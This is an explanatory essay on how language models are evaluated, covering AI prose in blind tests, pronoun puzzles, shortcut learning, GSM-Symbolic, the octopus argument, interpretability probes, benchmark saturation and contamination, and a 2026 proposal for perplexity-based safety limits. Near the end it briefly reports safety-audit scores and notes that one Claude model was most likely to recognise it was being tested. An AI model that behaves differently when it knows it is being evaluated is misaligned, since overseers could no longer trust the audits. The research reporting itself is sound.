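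The further training cost a median of $81 per author, including generating the text. Because the underlying model was the same GPT-4o, its earlier failure with expert readers was partly due to its default style, including frequent clichés, and a test of the standard version underestimated what the model could do. However, the human writers may not have done their best work, since they were paid $75 a passage to imitate someone else's style.

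The fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence (2025) posted eight very short stories on a blog, each about 350 words long. Some were by AI and the rest were by Lawrence and three other fantasy authors, including Robin Hobb. The four have sold about 15 million books between them. Readers could not reliably tell which stories were which, and they rated the AI ones higher (PC Gamer, *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories*). Lawrence notes that the people who vote in these tests like books and tend to give short stories low scores.

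The largest comparison was a New York Times quiz in March 2026. Chakrabarty and colleagues report that more than 86,000 readers took part and 54% preferred the AI-written text. According to the forum post *Problems with AI prose*, Claude Opus 4.5 received each famous passage and wrote its own version. Readers split evenly between a passage from Cormac McCarthy's *Blood Meridian* and Claude's version, although Claude did not have to invent the scene.

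Some researchers, however, have found a large gap in favor of human writers. *SAGE* (2026), which scores several layers of literary quality, compared AI-generated stories with classic and pulp fiction. The models came closest in representing emotion, but even there they scored 3.36, against 4.04 for pulp and 4.15 for the classics. Pulp fiction is formulaic and plentiful in training data, so a lack of examples is unlikely to explain the models' lower scores.

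### What readers' preferences measure

If readers rate a model's 350-word story as highly as a novelist's, the model can write a coherent and enjoyable story of that length. No language model could do that in 2015. Beyond this, the results depend a lot on who is reading. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) reviews earlier studies and finds, as Chakrabarty and colleagues did, that ordinary readers often favor AI text while literary experts favor human text. In the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues, general readers hardly agreed with one another about which passages were better written, while the trained writers agreed moderately.

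Sears and Weisberg (2026), in *Bot or not*, found that readers also rated a story higher when they believed a human had written it, whether or not one had. They gave 1,498 people a story by a human or by ChatGPT, and told half of them that a human had written it and half that ChatGPT had. The journalist Max Read, in *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?*, suggests that this preference explains the results of many blind tests, because readers guess which text is human, often wrongly, and then prefer it. He cites a 2024 study in which people identified AI poems correctly 46.6% of the time, probably because they mistook difficult human poems for incoherent machine output.

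This can't be the whole explanation, because Sears and Weisberg assigned the labels themselves and the AI-written stories still got higher ratings overall. If people believed the labels, they had no need to guess, so they must have liked something about the stories.

Read's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that a quiz asking which of two paragraphs reads better closely resembles the way chatbots are trained. Developers train them on people's choices between pairs of answers. A win shows that this training worked, but the same model may be much worse at writing that people rarely judge in pairs, such as a whole novel.

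Readers' preferences are also weak evidence of accuracy, as the article about the Methodists shows. And they stop showing progress once readers are evenly split, because a later model could be much better at planning a plot or checking its facts and still win about half of the comparisons between single paragraphs.

### Why longer texts are still a weakness

Most of these blind tests used texts of 500 words or fewer. Lawrence expected that with eight novellas of 20,000 words each, the humans would win every time, but could not persuade busy authors to write them or enough people to read them. This difficulty is one reason there is much less evidence about long texts.

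Mollick, who judged AI a bad long-form writer in October 2026, is not the only critic. *If you think AI can write your book* (Bransford, 2026) reports that literary agents and journals are overwhelmed with bad AI-written submissions, and that people are asking freelance editors to make AI-written novels sound human. Bransford sells editing services, and people who submit unedited AI novels may not be getting the best out of the models. But both critics give AI some credit for creativity. Bransford has got some interesting ideas from it, and Mollick praises the cleverness of a short video that Claude Fable 5.2 made from a single prompt (*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, 2026). Their complaint seems to be that AI struggles to sustain a long piece of writing.

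Long texts can fail by repeating themselves. *POLARIS* (2026) tested LongWriter-Zero-32B, a fairly small model built for long writing, and found that 58% of the lines in a typical story were exact copies of earlier lines. The repetition got worse as the stories got longer. The model also wrote about 10,000 words whether the prompt called for 2,000 or 12,000. The strongest models are much better than this one, so its results don't show how well they write. *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026) covers models up to GPT-5, whose essays averaged about 313,000 characters, the length of a short novel, compared with 36,000 for GPT-3.5. As the title indicates, models' patterns of repetition still differ from those of human text.

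Models also tend to repeat one another. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal D K and Hatzel, 2026) compared stories by ten models with stories people posted on an internet forum for the same kinds of prompts. The models' stories were consistently more alike than the human ones, and the most advanced models in particular converged on a generic plot. Telling the models what to avoid or raising the temperature added little variety. A reader who sees only one story would not notice the similarity, so a model can do well in blind comparisons even if its stories are very dull when read together.

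Translation tests a model's long prose without requiring it to invent a plot. In *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026), 15 keen readers compared human and AI translations of 8,000-word extracts from novels and other books. After reading both versions straight through, they preferred the human one in 19 of 30 cases, which is too few to rule out chance. When they compared the texts passage by passage, they chose the human version 522 times out of 772, or 68%. The AI translations also varied more in quality within a book. But readers struggled to tell which version was which, so models can produce readable prose for 30 pages when an author has supplied the story.

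Book sales suggest a similar weakness, though less directly. Holloway, in *News Summary*, describes a study of more than 14,000 self-published books in which those with signs of AI generation sold less than those written by humans. People who use AI to write a book may also spend less time on the cover, editing and marketing, which could explain the lower sales.

Some of the weakness may come from the setup around the model. In *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, Wan and Chen (2026) built an agent that tracks a story's state as it writes. They used it with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash to generate stories of between 10,000 and 100,000 words. Neither consistency nor writing quality fell noticeably as the stories grew longer. Both were scored on benchmarks, and the steady scores show only that the longer stories were about as good as the shorter ones, not that they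 were good. The result suggests that better tools can keep a long story consistent, even if the model's prose stays the same.

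## Experiments on whether models understand sentences

"Understanding" a sentence can mean at least two things. A model may behave as if it understood the sentence, for example by answering questions about it correctly. It may also contain something that represents the situation the sentence describes, such as which of two objects is bigger. Researchers can test behaviour by asking questions, but a model may answer correctly using a shortcut that does not involve representing the situation. Researchers have to look inside the model to find out whether it contains such a representation.

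### Pronoun puzzles

In 2010, Hector Levesque proposed testing AI with Winograd schemas, pairs of sentences in which changing one word changes what a pronoun refers to. They are named after the computer scientist Terry Winograd. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large", "it" means the trophy. If the last word is "small", "it" means the suitcase. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) explains why the sentences come in pairs. The test uses one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, so a rule that gives the same answer for both, such as "pick the nearest noun", is right only half the time. To do better, a system has to use the word that differs, which in the trophy example seems to require knowing that large things don't fit into small containers.

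The designers also tried to exclude pairs with giveaways. They rejected "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant" because pills can't be pregnant. Another rejected sentence said that a racecar zoomed past a school bus because it was going so fast. The giveaway was that "racecar" and "fast" often appear together.

*The First Winograd Schema Challenge at IJCAI-16*, by Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz, describes the only contest based on Winograd schemas, which six programs from four teams entered in 2016. The opening round had 60 pronoun problems, most of them taken from published writing, such as "The donkey wished a wart on its hind leg would disappear, and it did." The best program scored 58% after the organizers corrected a fault in the input files, while people scored above 90%. Guessing would have scored about 45%, because some problems had more than two possible answers,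 according to a contestant's account, *Winograd Schema Challenge 2016 results* (2019). No program did well enough to reach the next round, which would have used true Winograd schemas.

Most of the entries relied on hand-built knowledge. A language model needs none, because it can replace "it" with "the trophy" and then with "the suitcase", and choose the sentence to which it assigns the higher probability. *A Simple Method for Commonsense Reasoning* (2018) used this approach to reach 63.7% on a standard set of 273 Winograd sentences, up from a previous best of 52.8%. GPT-2 scored 70.7% in 2019, according to OpenCodePapers' *Coreference Resolution on Winograd Schema*. By November 2019, a transformer with extra training on similar puzzles had reached 90.1%, not far below the roughly 95% that people score. GPT-3 scored about 88% in 2020 without that extra training.

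Some of the 273 sentences were easier than intended. In one, a tree crashes through the roof of a house during a storm, and the owner has to get "it" repaired. People often repair roofs and rarely repair trees, so word association is enough to work out what "it" refers to. However, Kocijan and colleagues cite a count of only 37 such sentences. A system that got all of them right and guessed the rest would score about 57%.

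Memorization explains little of GPT-3's score on the Winograd sentences. OpenAI flagged 45% of them for overlap with the model's training data, but *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* reports a score only 2.6% lower on the rest. Wording seems to matter more. *WinoWhat* (2025) paraphrased sentences from WinoGrande, a larger collection of similar puzzles, and every model it tested did worse on the paraphrases.

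Kocijan and colleagues, two of whom helped develop the challenge, now think that solving Winograd schemas doesn't show common sense. The writer Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis of this in 2011, predicting that engineers would find clever tricks for one narrow type of sentence. A few hundred sentences can't cover everything people know about the world, but GPT-3 had no training aimed at these puzzles, so its score is hard to attribute to engineers' tricks. It had learned many facts of this kind from ordinary text, including how "large" and "small" relate to whether a trophy fits in a suitcase.

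### Shortcuts in reading tests

Other tests have shown how well a system can do by relying on tricks. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, published by Bowman, Angeli and colleagues in 2015, introduced a set of 570,152 pairs of sentences. About 2,500 online workers read photo captions without seeing the photos and wrote three sentences for each. One had to be definitely true of the photo, one possibly true and one definitely false. For "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions suggested "There are animals outdoors", "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" and "The pets are sitting on a couch".

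A system receives the caption and one of the three sentences, and must identify which kind of sentence it is. Random guessing would be right about 33% of the time. In 2015, a fairly simple classifier that compared the words in the two sentences scored 78.2%, and an LSTM did about as well. By 2018, the best systems scored above 86%.

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, then trained a simple classifier on the workers' sentences without the captions. It was right 67% of the time, even though nobody can tell whether "There are animals outdoors" is true of a photo they know nothing about.

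It could do this because the workers had fallen into habits. To write a false sentence quickly, they often added a word like "nobody" or "no", or said that someone was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. Many captions were about dogs, so the workers wrote false sentences about cats. For true sentences they used general words such as "animal" and "outdoors", which both appear in the example from the instructions. Sentences that might be true tended to be longer, because the workers added a detail or a purpose.

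Gururangan and colleagues then split the test into easy sentences, which their classifier had got right, and hard ones, which it had got wrong. The best full system they tried scored 86.5% overall, but 93.4% on the easy sentences and 72.7% on the hard ones, so its overall score overstated its ability to compare two sentences. The system must still have been using the captions as well, because one that relied only on the same habits would have failed on nearly all the hard sentences.

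Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, changed a reading test to check whether systems were relying on shortcuts. The test asks questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, and the answer is always a phrase in the paragraph. One paragraph says that John Elway led the Broncos to victory in Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38, and the question asks for the quarterback who was 38 in that game. A leading system answered correctly. When Jia and Liang added the sentence "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV" to the end of the paragraph, the system changed its answer to Jeff Dean.

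To make such sentences, a program changed the names, numbers and other key words in the question, invented an answer of the right type, and combined the altered question and invented answer into a statement. Online workers corrected the grammar and removed any sentence that contradicted the true answer. The researchers scored each system by how much the words in its answer overlapped with those in the correct answer, with 100 for a perfect match. The average score across 16 published systems fell from 75.4 to 36.4.

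That experiment gave each system up to five added sentences, one at a time, and counted its worst answer. People's scores also fell under this rule, from 92.6 to 79.5, partly because someone who answers a question five times has more chances to make a mistake. With a single added sentence chosen at random, people scored 89.2 and the systems averaged about 46, so the systems were much easier to mislead. They seem to have learned to look for a phrase of the right type near words from the question. Meaningless strings of words, chosen to confuse the systems, brought the average score of four of them below 7.

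Training naturally produces shortcuts like these. If the word "nobody" helps predict the answer, a network will learn to use it. New questions written in the same way contain the same clues, so a model that relies on the shortcut can still score well on them. To detect the shortcut, researchers have to remove the clue or add a misleading one, then check whether the score drops.

### Changed numbers and irrelevant clauses

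Researchers have given more recent language models a similar test using school mathematics. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), most of them at Apple, took 100 word problems from GSM8K, a popular set that models might have seen in training. They turned each problem into a template with blanks for the names and numbers, and generated 50 new versions from each template. They reasoned that a model that actually works out the answers should do about as well on the new versions as on the originals.

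Most of the 25 models did somewhat worse. Phi-3.5-mini, a small model from Microsoft, fell from 88.0% to 82.1%, while GPT-4o's score hardly changed. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names did.

Adding an irrelevant clause lowered accuracy far more. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. With such clauses added, GPT-4o's accuracy dropped from 94.9% to 63.0%, and the worst-affected model's fell by more than 65%. Many models still failed after seeing eight solved versions of the same problem without the extra clause. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that models imitate reasoning steps from their training data rather than reason logically.

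The evidence from changed numbers is weak. ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* notes that a score on 100 problems can move by several points through chance. It calculates that only three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the new versions, and one did significantly better. The new numbers were also sometimes larger. One original problem involved 62 toys, but its template allowed only totals between 100 and 500. Larger numbers lead to more arithmetic errors, which are not failures to understand the problem. For Phi-3.5-mini, the post estimates that the larger numbers in this one template would lower accuracy by 4.5 percentage points, close to the model's total drop of 5.9.

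Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran the experiment on 20 of the models in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, using a method that allows for some problems being harder than others. The changes made a statistically significant difference for eight models, and larger numbers accounted for half of those cases. For five of the eight, the effect disappeared with each of four other prompts, two of which asked the model to write a short program instead of doing the arithmetic itself.

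The drop in accuracy from irrelevant clauses is harder to dismiss because all 25 models did significantly worse, though some of the clauses may have been relevant. Apple never released these problems, so *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to write new clauses for 945 problems. Accuracy again fell sharply for the three models tested, GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 itself. The study then used GPT-5.5 to check which clauses were truly irrelevant. GPT-5.5 approved only 117, such as one about a bulk discount for orders larger than the one in the problem. On those 117 problems, accuracy fell by zero to two percentage points, which could be chance.

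The researchers conclude that the models were sensibly treating the extra information as a hint, which is partly convincing. GPT-4o also coped with the 117 approved clauses, so the 2024 results overstated the weakness of models even at that time. But GPT-5.5 judged the clauses strictly. It rejected a remark that bags had held a different weight "last season", which a careful reader would ignore, and it is also a mistake to subtract Oliver's small kiwis. Opus 4.6, one of the strongest models of early 2026, could apparently still be misled by a clause that seemed relevant. Jia and Liang had tested people on their problems, but neither of these studies did, so it is unclear how many people would make the same mistake.

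Changing the numbers in a problem can also still make models much less accurate outside English. Mila's *Kosei Uemura* page describes MGSM-Pro, a similar test in nine languages. Models did much worse on it with new digits in many of the languages that have little training text. But by late 2026 models were proving theorems that nobody had proved before, which is strong evidence against the broader claim that they only imitate familiar steps.

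### The octopus argument

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) argue that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning, however well it scores on tests. They call the text "form", which includes marks on a page and bytes in a file. They define meaning as the relation between an expression and what the speaker intends to communicate, which is usually about something outside language. Understanding "Open the window!" means working out from the words what the speaker wants, which involves an actual window.

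Bender and Koller imagine two English speakers, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns and eventually learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

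The octopus can manage small talk because its replies only have to fit the conversation. When A describes inventing a coconut catapult, the octopus does not know what a coconut is, but it can reply "Cool idea, great job!", as B often did. A finds the reply meaningful because A assumes a person wrote it. When a bear later attacks, A has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon, but the octopus cannot help.

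In Bender and Koller's argument, the octopus can listen for as long as it likes, but nothing in the messages connects the word "coconut" to coconuts, and more messages of the same kind won't supply the connection. They make the same point about a model that trains on all the Java code on the website GitHub but never sees what any program does when it runs. If someone then asks the model for a program's output, it has had no way to learn what the instructions do.

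They add that children don't learn language from form alone either. In one experiment they cite, babies learning English picked up distinctions between Mandarin sounds from a person in the room but not from television.

Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the bear problem, and it generated the reply "You're not going to get away with this!" Today's chatbots give sensible advice about bears and can explain how to build a catapult. Bender and Koller expected that a system without meaning would have to memorize endless pairs of messages and replies, because people always have new things to say. That expectation looks wrong, because models now respond well to many sentences that nobody has written before.

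However, this does not refute the main argument. Developers train current models on images as well as text, on people's ratings, and on the results of running code. Bender and Koller accept that a model can learn some meaning from such data. They even accept that Java code on GitHub includes tests listing the correct outputs for given inputs, although they say a system would need help from its designers to interpret them. GPT-3 is a better test case because it learned from text alone. It could usually tell whether the trophy or the suitcase was too small, but its answers cannot show whether it relied on anything more than patterns of words.

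### Evidence from inside models

The board game Othello offers a way to check. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board, and each move flips any of the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. *Emergent World Representations* (Li et al., 2022) trained a small GPT model only on lists of moves, such as "D3, C5". Like the octopus, the model received only strings of symbols, with no description of the rules or picture of the board. It learned to predict which moves could come next.

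The model's predictions were almost always legal moves. It could not have memorized the games, because Othello has far too many possible sequences. Whether a move is legal depends on which discs are where, so a model that keeps track of the board would have an advantage. But it might also have learned many rules of thumb about which moves tend to follow which.

To find out, Li and colleagues trained a second, much smaller network, known as a probe, to work out the state of each square from the first model's internal activity. It got nearly every square right. But a model can contain information that it doesn't use, so the researchers then altered the activity to make the probe identify a disc as the other player's. The model proposed moves that were legal on the altered board, which suggests strongly that it was using a representation of the board to choose its moves.

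Nanda and colleagues simplified this result in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). A probe that only adds up weighted values can read the board if it looks for "my discs" and "your discs" instead of black and white. This is strong evidence that the model keeps track of the discs, because such a simple probe probably could not work out the position itself. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) repeats the experiment with several other language models and concludes that they also learn the layout of the board.

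Ordinary language is much messier than Othello. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic applied related methods to a commercial chatbot, Claude 3.5 Haiku, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. When they asked it for the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found internal activity corresponding to Texas, which the question did not mention, before the model answered "Austin". When they replaced this activity with the pattern for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The model was combining two facts, that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin, instead of just associating "Dallas" and "capital" with "Austin".

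These experiments are evidence against the claim that language models contain only statistics about which words go together. They don't fully answer Bender and Koller, because a model can represent a board without being connected to any physical board. The same numbers inside the model could describe any other game with the same structure. Bender and Koller considered an early version of the objection based on internal representations, and replied that these capture some aspects of meaning but lack any connection to things outside language.

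Their opponents can reply that this standard is too strict. They can argue that a model has much of what people ordinarily mean by understanding if its internal states match the structure of a situation and it uses them to answer new questions about that situation. This part of the dispute is about how to define "understanding", so better experiments may never settle it.

Experiments could settle how often models rely on such representations rather than on shortcuts, but so far they have covered only a small part of what models do. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

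## Scores on standard tests from 2015 to 2026

Researchers have studied the inner workings of only a few language models, but they have given nearly all of them standard tests. The questions stay the same, so anyone can compare models released years apart. However, few tests have stayed useful for long, because models reached top scores on one after another. Researchers have had to track progress with a series of harder and harder tests.

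### How to read a score

In 2020, Hendrycks and colleagues published Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU), a test with about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-2 scored 32.4% and GPT-3 43.9%. GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023, GPT-4o 88.7% in 2024 and GPT-4.1 90.2% in 2025.

Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. GPT-2 scored 32.4%, only a little better.

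Whether a model can truthfully be called "human-level" on the test depends on which people it is compared with. Online workers with no special training scored 34.5%. Hendrycks and colleagues also estimated, partly from the published results of real exams, that experts answering in their own fields would score 89.8%. GPT-3 had passed the online workers' score by 2020, but GPT-4 was still below the expert estimate in 2023.

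About 6.5% of MMLU questions contain errors, so a score of 100% is not a realistic expectation. Understanding AI concludes that a model can't score much above 93% without cheating. The limit is slightly higher, because a model will sometimes match a faulty answer key by luck. A model that did so on a quarter of the faulty questions, and answered all the others correctly, would score about 95%. By either estimate, GPT-4.1 had only a few points left to gain, and AI companies have since stopped reporting MMLU scores.

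Scores are easier to compare as a share of the distance between guessing and the highest attainable score. Epoch AI calculates this share for another test by subtracting the guessing rate from the score and dividing by the difference between the maximum and the guessing rate. On MMLU, with a guessing rate of 25% and a maximum of 93%, GPT-2 had covered 11% of the distance, GPT-3 28%, GPT-4 90% and GPT-4.1 96%. The gain from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was more than 60% of the full distance.

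Scores on most tests start near the guessing rate, rise quickly once the questions are about as hard as models can manage, and flatten near the maximum. The test is then saturated, meaning that it no longer separates strong models from one another, so flat scores at this stage are poor evidence that progress has stopped.

### From eighth-grade science to Humanity's Last Exam

The eighth-grade science contest of 2016 also used questions with four options, so guessing would have scored about 25%. The winner scored just under 60%. In 2019 the Allen Institute for AI, which had organized the contest, announced that its program Aristo had scored more than 90% on New York State's eighth-grade science exam. The exam had different questions, and the researchers left out any that needed a diagram or a written answer, but a rise of 30 points is too large for the choice of questions to explain. Much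 of the improvement near the end of this period came from adding BERT, a transformer that Google had pretrained on books and Wikipedia and released in 2018.

The next tests in the chain each began with a wide gap between models and people.

| Test | Introduced | Early score | People's score | When models caught up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | June 2016 | 51 | 91 | 2018, after about two years |
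| GLUE | April 2018 | 70 | 87 | June 2019, after 14 months |
| SuperGLUE | May 2019 | 71 | 90 | January 2021, after 20 months |
| MMLU | September 2020 | 44 | 90 (experts, estimated) | December 2023, after 39 months |
| GPQA | November 2023 | 39 | 70 (experts) | September 2024, after 10 months |
| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | under 10 | no baseline | |

SQuAD is the set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs to which Jia and Liang added misleading sentences in 2017. BERT scored 93 on the original version in October 2018, two points above people. The human score understates how well people read, because many of the points they lost were for choosing a slightly longer or shorter phrase than other crowdworkers had. A model trained on 80,000 examples can learn which phrasing the crowdworkers preferred. In 2018, SQuAD's designers also released a version that included 50,000 questions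 the paragraphs do not answer. The best system at first scored 66 on this version, compared with 89 for people, and models closed the gap in about a year.

GLUE averages scores on nine tasks, such as deciding whether a sentence is grammatical or whether two questions mean the same thing. SuperGLUE, which includes a set of Winograd sentences, replaced it a month before models matched human scores on GLUE.

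MMLU shifted the focus of testing from language skills to knowledge, and it lasted the longest of the six tests. In December 2023, Google became the first to report a score above the estimated level of human experts, with Gemini Ultra. The model worked through each question 32 times, and Google used the most common answer when enough of the attempts agreed. Models that answered each question only once took several more months to pass the expert level.

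Rein and colleagues designed GPQA to contain questions that a clever person could not answer by searching the web. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote its 448 questions. Other specialists in the same field scored 65%. Highly educated people from other fields scored 34%, although they could use the web and spent more than half an hour on a typical question. GPT-4 scored 39%. In September 2024 OpenAI tested its reasoning model o1 on the 198 most reliable questions. The model scored 77%, compared with about 70% for experts OpenAI had hired. *It's getting harder to measure just how good AI is getting* (Piper, 2025) already counted GPQA among the tests that models had saturated. Gemini 3 Pro then reached about 92% in November 2025. On a 198-question test, a difference of one percentage point is about two questions.

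Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions from nearly a thousand contributors, on subjects from Roman inscriptions to hummingbird anatomy. The organizers, the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, kept only questions that the leading models of 2024 got wrong, which partly explains the low early scores. GPT-4o scored about 3% and o1 about 9%. By November 2025 Gemini 3 Pro scored 37.5% without using tools, and in April 2026 Anthropic reported a score above 50% for Claude Mythos Preview. Several stronger generations of models have followed since then. Nobody knows the highest attainable score, because some of the official answers may be wrong. In 2025 the research organization FutureHouse checked the chemistry and biology questions and estimated that published research contradicted 29% of the official answers, although the organizers' own review found fewer problems.

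Benaich wrote in October 2026 that scores on mathematics, science and coding tests meant to challenge models for years were nearing their ceilings within months. The table only partly supports the idea that tests last less and less time. GPQA lasted ten months and MMLU more than three years, but back in 2019 GLUE had lasted only fourteen months. How long a test lasts depends on its difficulty as well as on how fast models improve. A model needed only about 70% on GPQA to match the experts OpenAI hired. The content of the tests is better evidence of progress. In 2016 the best program got four in ten questions for 13-year-olds wrong, and by 2024 a model was outscoring specialists on questions designed to be hard to answer with a web search.

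### Contamination

A model may also score well because the questions were in its training data. People copy benchmarks onto websites, quote them in papers and discuss the answers in forums, and developers then collect this text for training. Developers can find and remove exact copies, but they usually miss paraphrases and translations.

In 2024, researchers at Scale AI wrote a new version of GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, to measure how much familiarity with the old problems raised models' scores. People wrote all 1,205 new problems without help from language models. The researchers matched the new set to the old one on how many steps a solution takes, how large the answers are and how often people get them right. They kept the new problems private so that no model could have trained on them. If a model did much better on the old set than on the new one, familiarity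 was the most likely explanation.

Some models scored as much as 8 percentage points lower on the new problems. The gap tended to be larger for models that assigned a high probability to the exact wording of the old problems, as one would expect if those models had partly memorized them. The leading models of the time showed little or no gap, and every model solved many problems it could not have seen.

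An error of 8 points can reverse the order of two models with close scores, but it could not account for a rise from 32% to 90% on MMLU. Contamination can be far more severe when developers are careless or dishonest. In 2023, Yang and colleagues deliberately trained a model with 13 billion parameters on reworded MMLU questions. Its score rose from about 55% to 86%, level with GPT-4, and a search for copied strings did not detect the reworded questions.

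Newer tests reduce the risk by keeping their questions private or by using material written after a model's training ended. But outsiders can't check private questions for mistakes, and a test that changes every few months can't show progress over a decade.

### Perplexity

Perplexity has a much longer record than any of these tests, because researchers can calculate it for any language model and any text. If a text has N tokens, and p(token) is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, then

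perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(token)).

Perplexity is the average of the penalty used in training, converted back from a logarithm. Suppose a model gives two successive tokens probabilities of 60% and 2%. The penalties are 0.5 and 3.9, and their average is 2.2. The perplexity is therefore about 9, the same as if the model were choosing between nine equally likely tokens.

For many years researchers compared language models on the Penn Treebank, a collection of *Wall Street Journal* articles from 1989.

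| Model | Perplexity | Training text |
|---|---|---|
| Large LSTM (2014) | 78 | About 930,000 words from the same collection |
| GPT-2 (2019) | 36 | Eight million web pages |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 20 | About 300 billion tokens, mostly from the web |

These models' scores are not directly comparable. The LSTM was trained on articles from the same newspaper, in the same format as the test, while GPT-2 and GPT-3 had no special preparation for it. However, GPT-3 was trained on roughly 300,000 times as much text as the LSTM. By 2017, researchers had reduced an LSTM's perplexity to 57 using only the original training articles, so better methods explain a good part of the improvement, but no one came near 20 without more text and larger models. Contamination probably contributed little. OpenAI left out several similar tests because their text, much of it from Wikipedia, was in GPT-3's training data,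 but it kept the Penn Treebank because the articles are older than the web.

The fall in perplexity from 78 to 20 makes whole sentences far more probable. At a perplexity of 78, the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the correct words is about 1 in 78, so a 20-word sentence has a probability of (1/78)²⁰, or about 1.4 × 10⁻³⁸. At a perplexity of 20, the probability is (1/20)²⁰, or about 9.5 × 10⁻²⁷, which is about 660 billion times higher. A model that assigns so much less probability to wrong continuations will also produce far fewer of them when it writes.

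### A proposal to limit AI by its perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that most techniques in modern AI harness an intelligence that comes from a single process, training a model to predict a very large body of text. Pachocki therefore proposed that AI companies compare their models by perplexity and base shared safety standards on it. Each company would commit not to go below a certain perplexity until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

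OpenAI published the logarithm of the perplexity for its models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. *OpenAI 公开大模型 "困惑度" 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report, lists the abilities that Pachocki links to each level. GPT-3.5, at about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could reason usefully in written steps. Models below 0.8 made major advances in cybersecurity and higher mathematics, and at about 0.76 they began to solve long-open mathematical problems. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. These values can't be compared with GPT-3's 20, which was measured on newspaper prose. They are much lower partly because code is far more predictable.

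A week later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took up the idea in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they call perplexity the "closest approximation of model IQ". They want companies to show they have enough safeguards before passing each threshold, and would loosen the limits as safety methods improve. They do not propose a first limit or say who would check that companies kept to it.

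Perplexity has advantages for this purpose. It sums up a broad range of skills in one number, it does not saturate the way a set of exam questions does, and developers can measure it before they train a model to use tools or pursue goals. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, accepts much of this. He calls perplexity an excellent research tool and publishes Anthropic's own figures in return, but gives three reasons why it would make a poor limit.

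Perplexity does not measure the effects of reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of Kaplan's article, gives these figures for four OpenAI models. The last column is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests.

| Model | Log-perplexity (lower is better) | Combined test score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
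| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, a much more capable model. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical pretraining results, but their combined scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

Kaplan also expects companies to manipulate the measure. A developer could change the last phase of training, or add a second objective, so that perplexity looked worse but the finished model was just as capable. Customers don't pay for low perplexity, so this would hardly hurt the developer. By contrast, making a model look weak on tests of useful work usually means making it less useful or lying about the results.

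Kaplan's remaining concern is that a cap on pretraining would push companies to use more reinforcement learning on smaller models. Among four recent Claude models, those with stronger pretraining behaved better in automated safety audits, with scores for bad behavior falling from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for Claude Fable 5.2. This is weak evidence because all four models come from one company, and Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognize that it was being tested, as Kaplan acknowledges.

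The objection about reinforcement learning is the strongest, and Pachocki had already acknowledged that written reasoning can greatly improve a model's results without lowering its perplexity. The two companies' positions are closer than they sound, because Pachocki proposed combining perplexity with other measurements, and Kaplan would keep it as an early warning alongside tests of finished models. Mowshowitz (2026) adds in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that scores are hard to compare between models that divide text into tokens differently or learned from different data.

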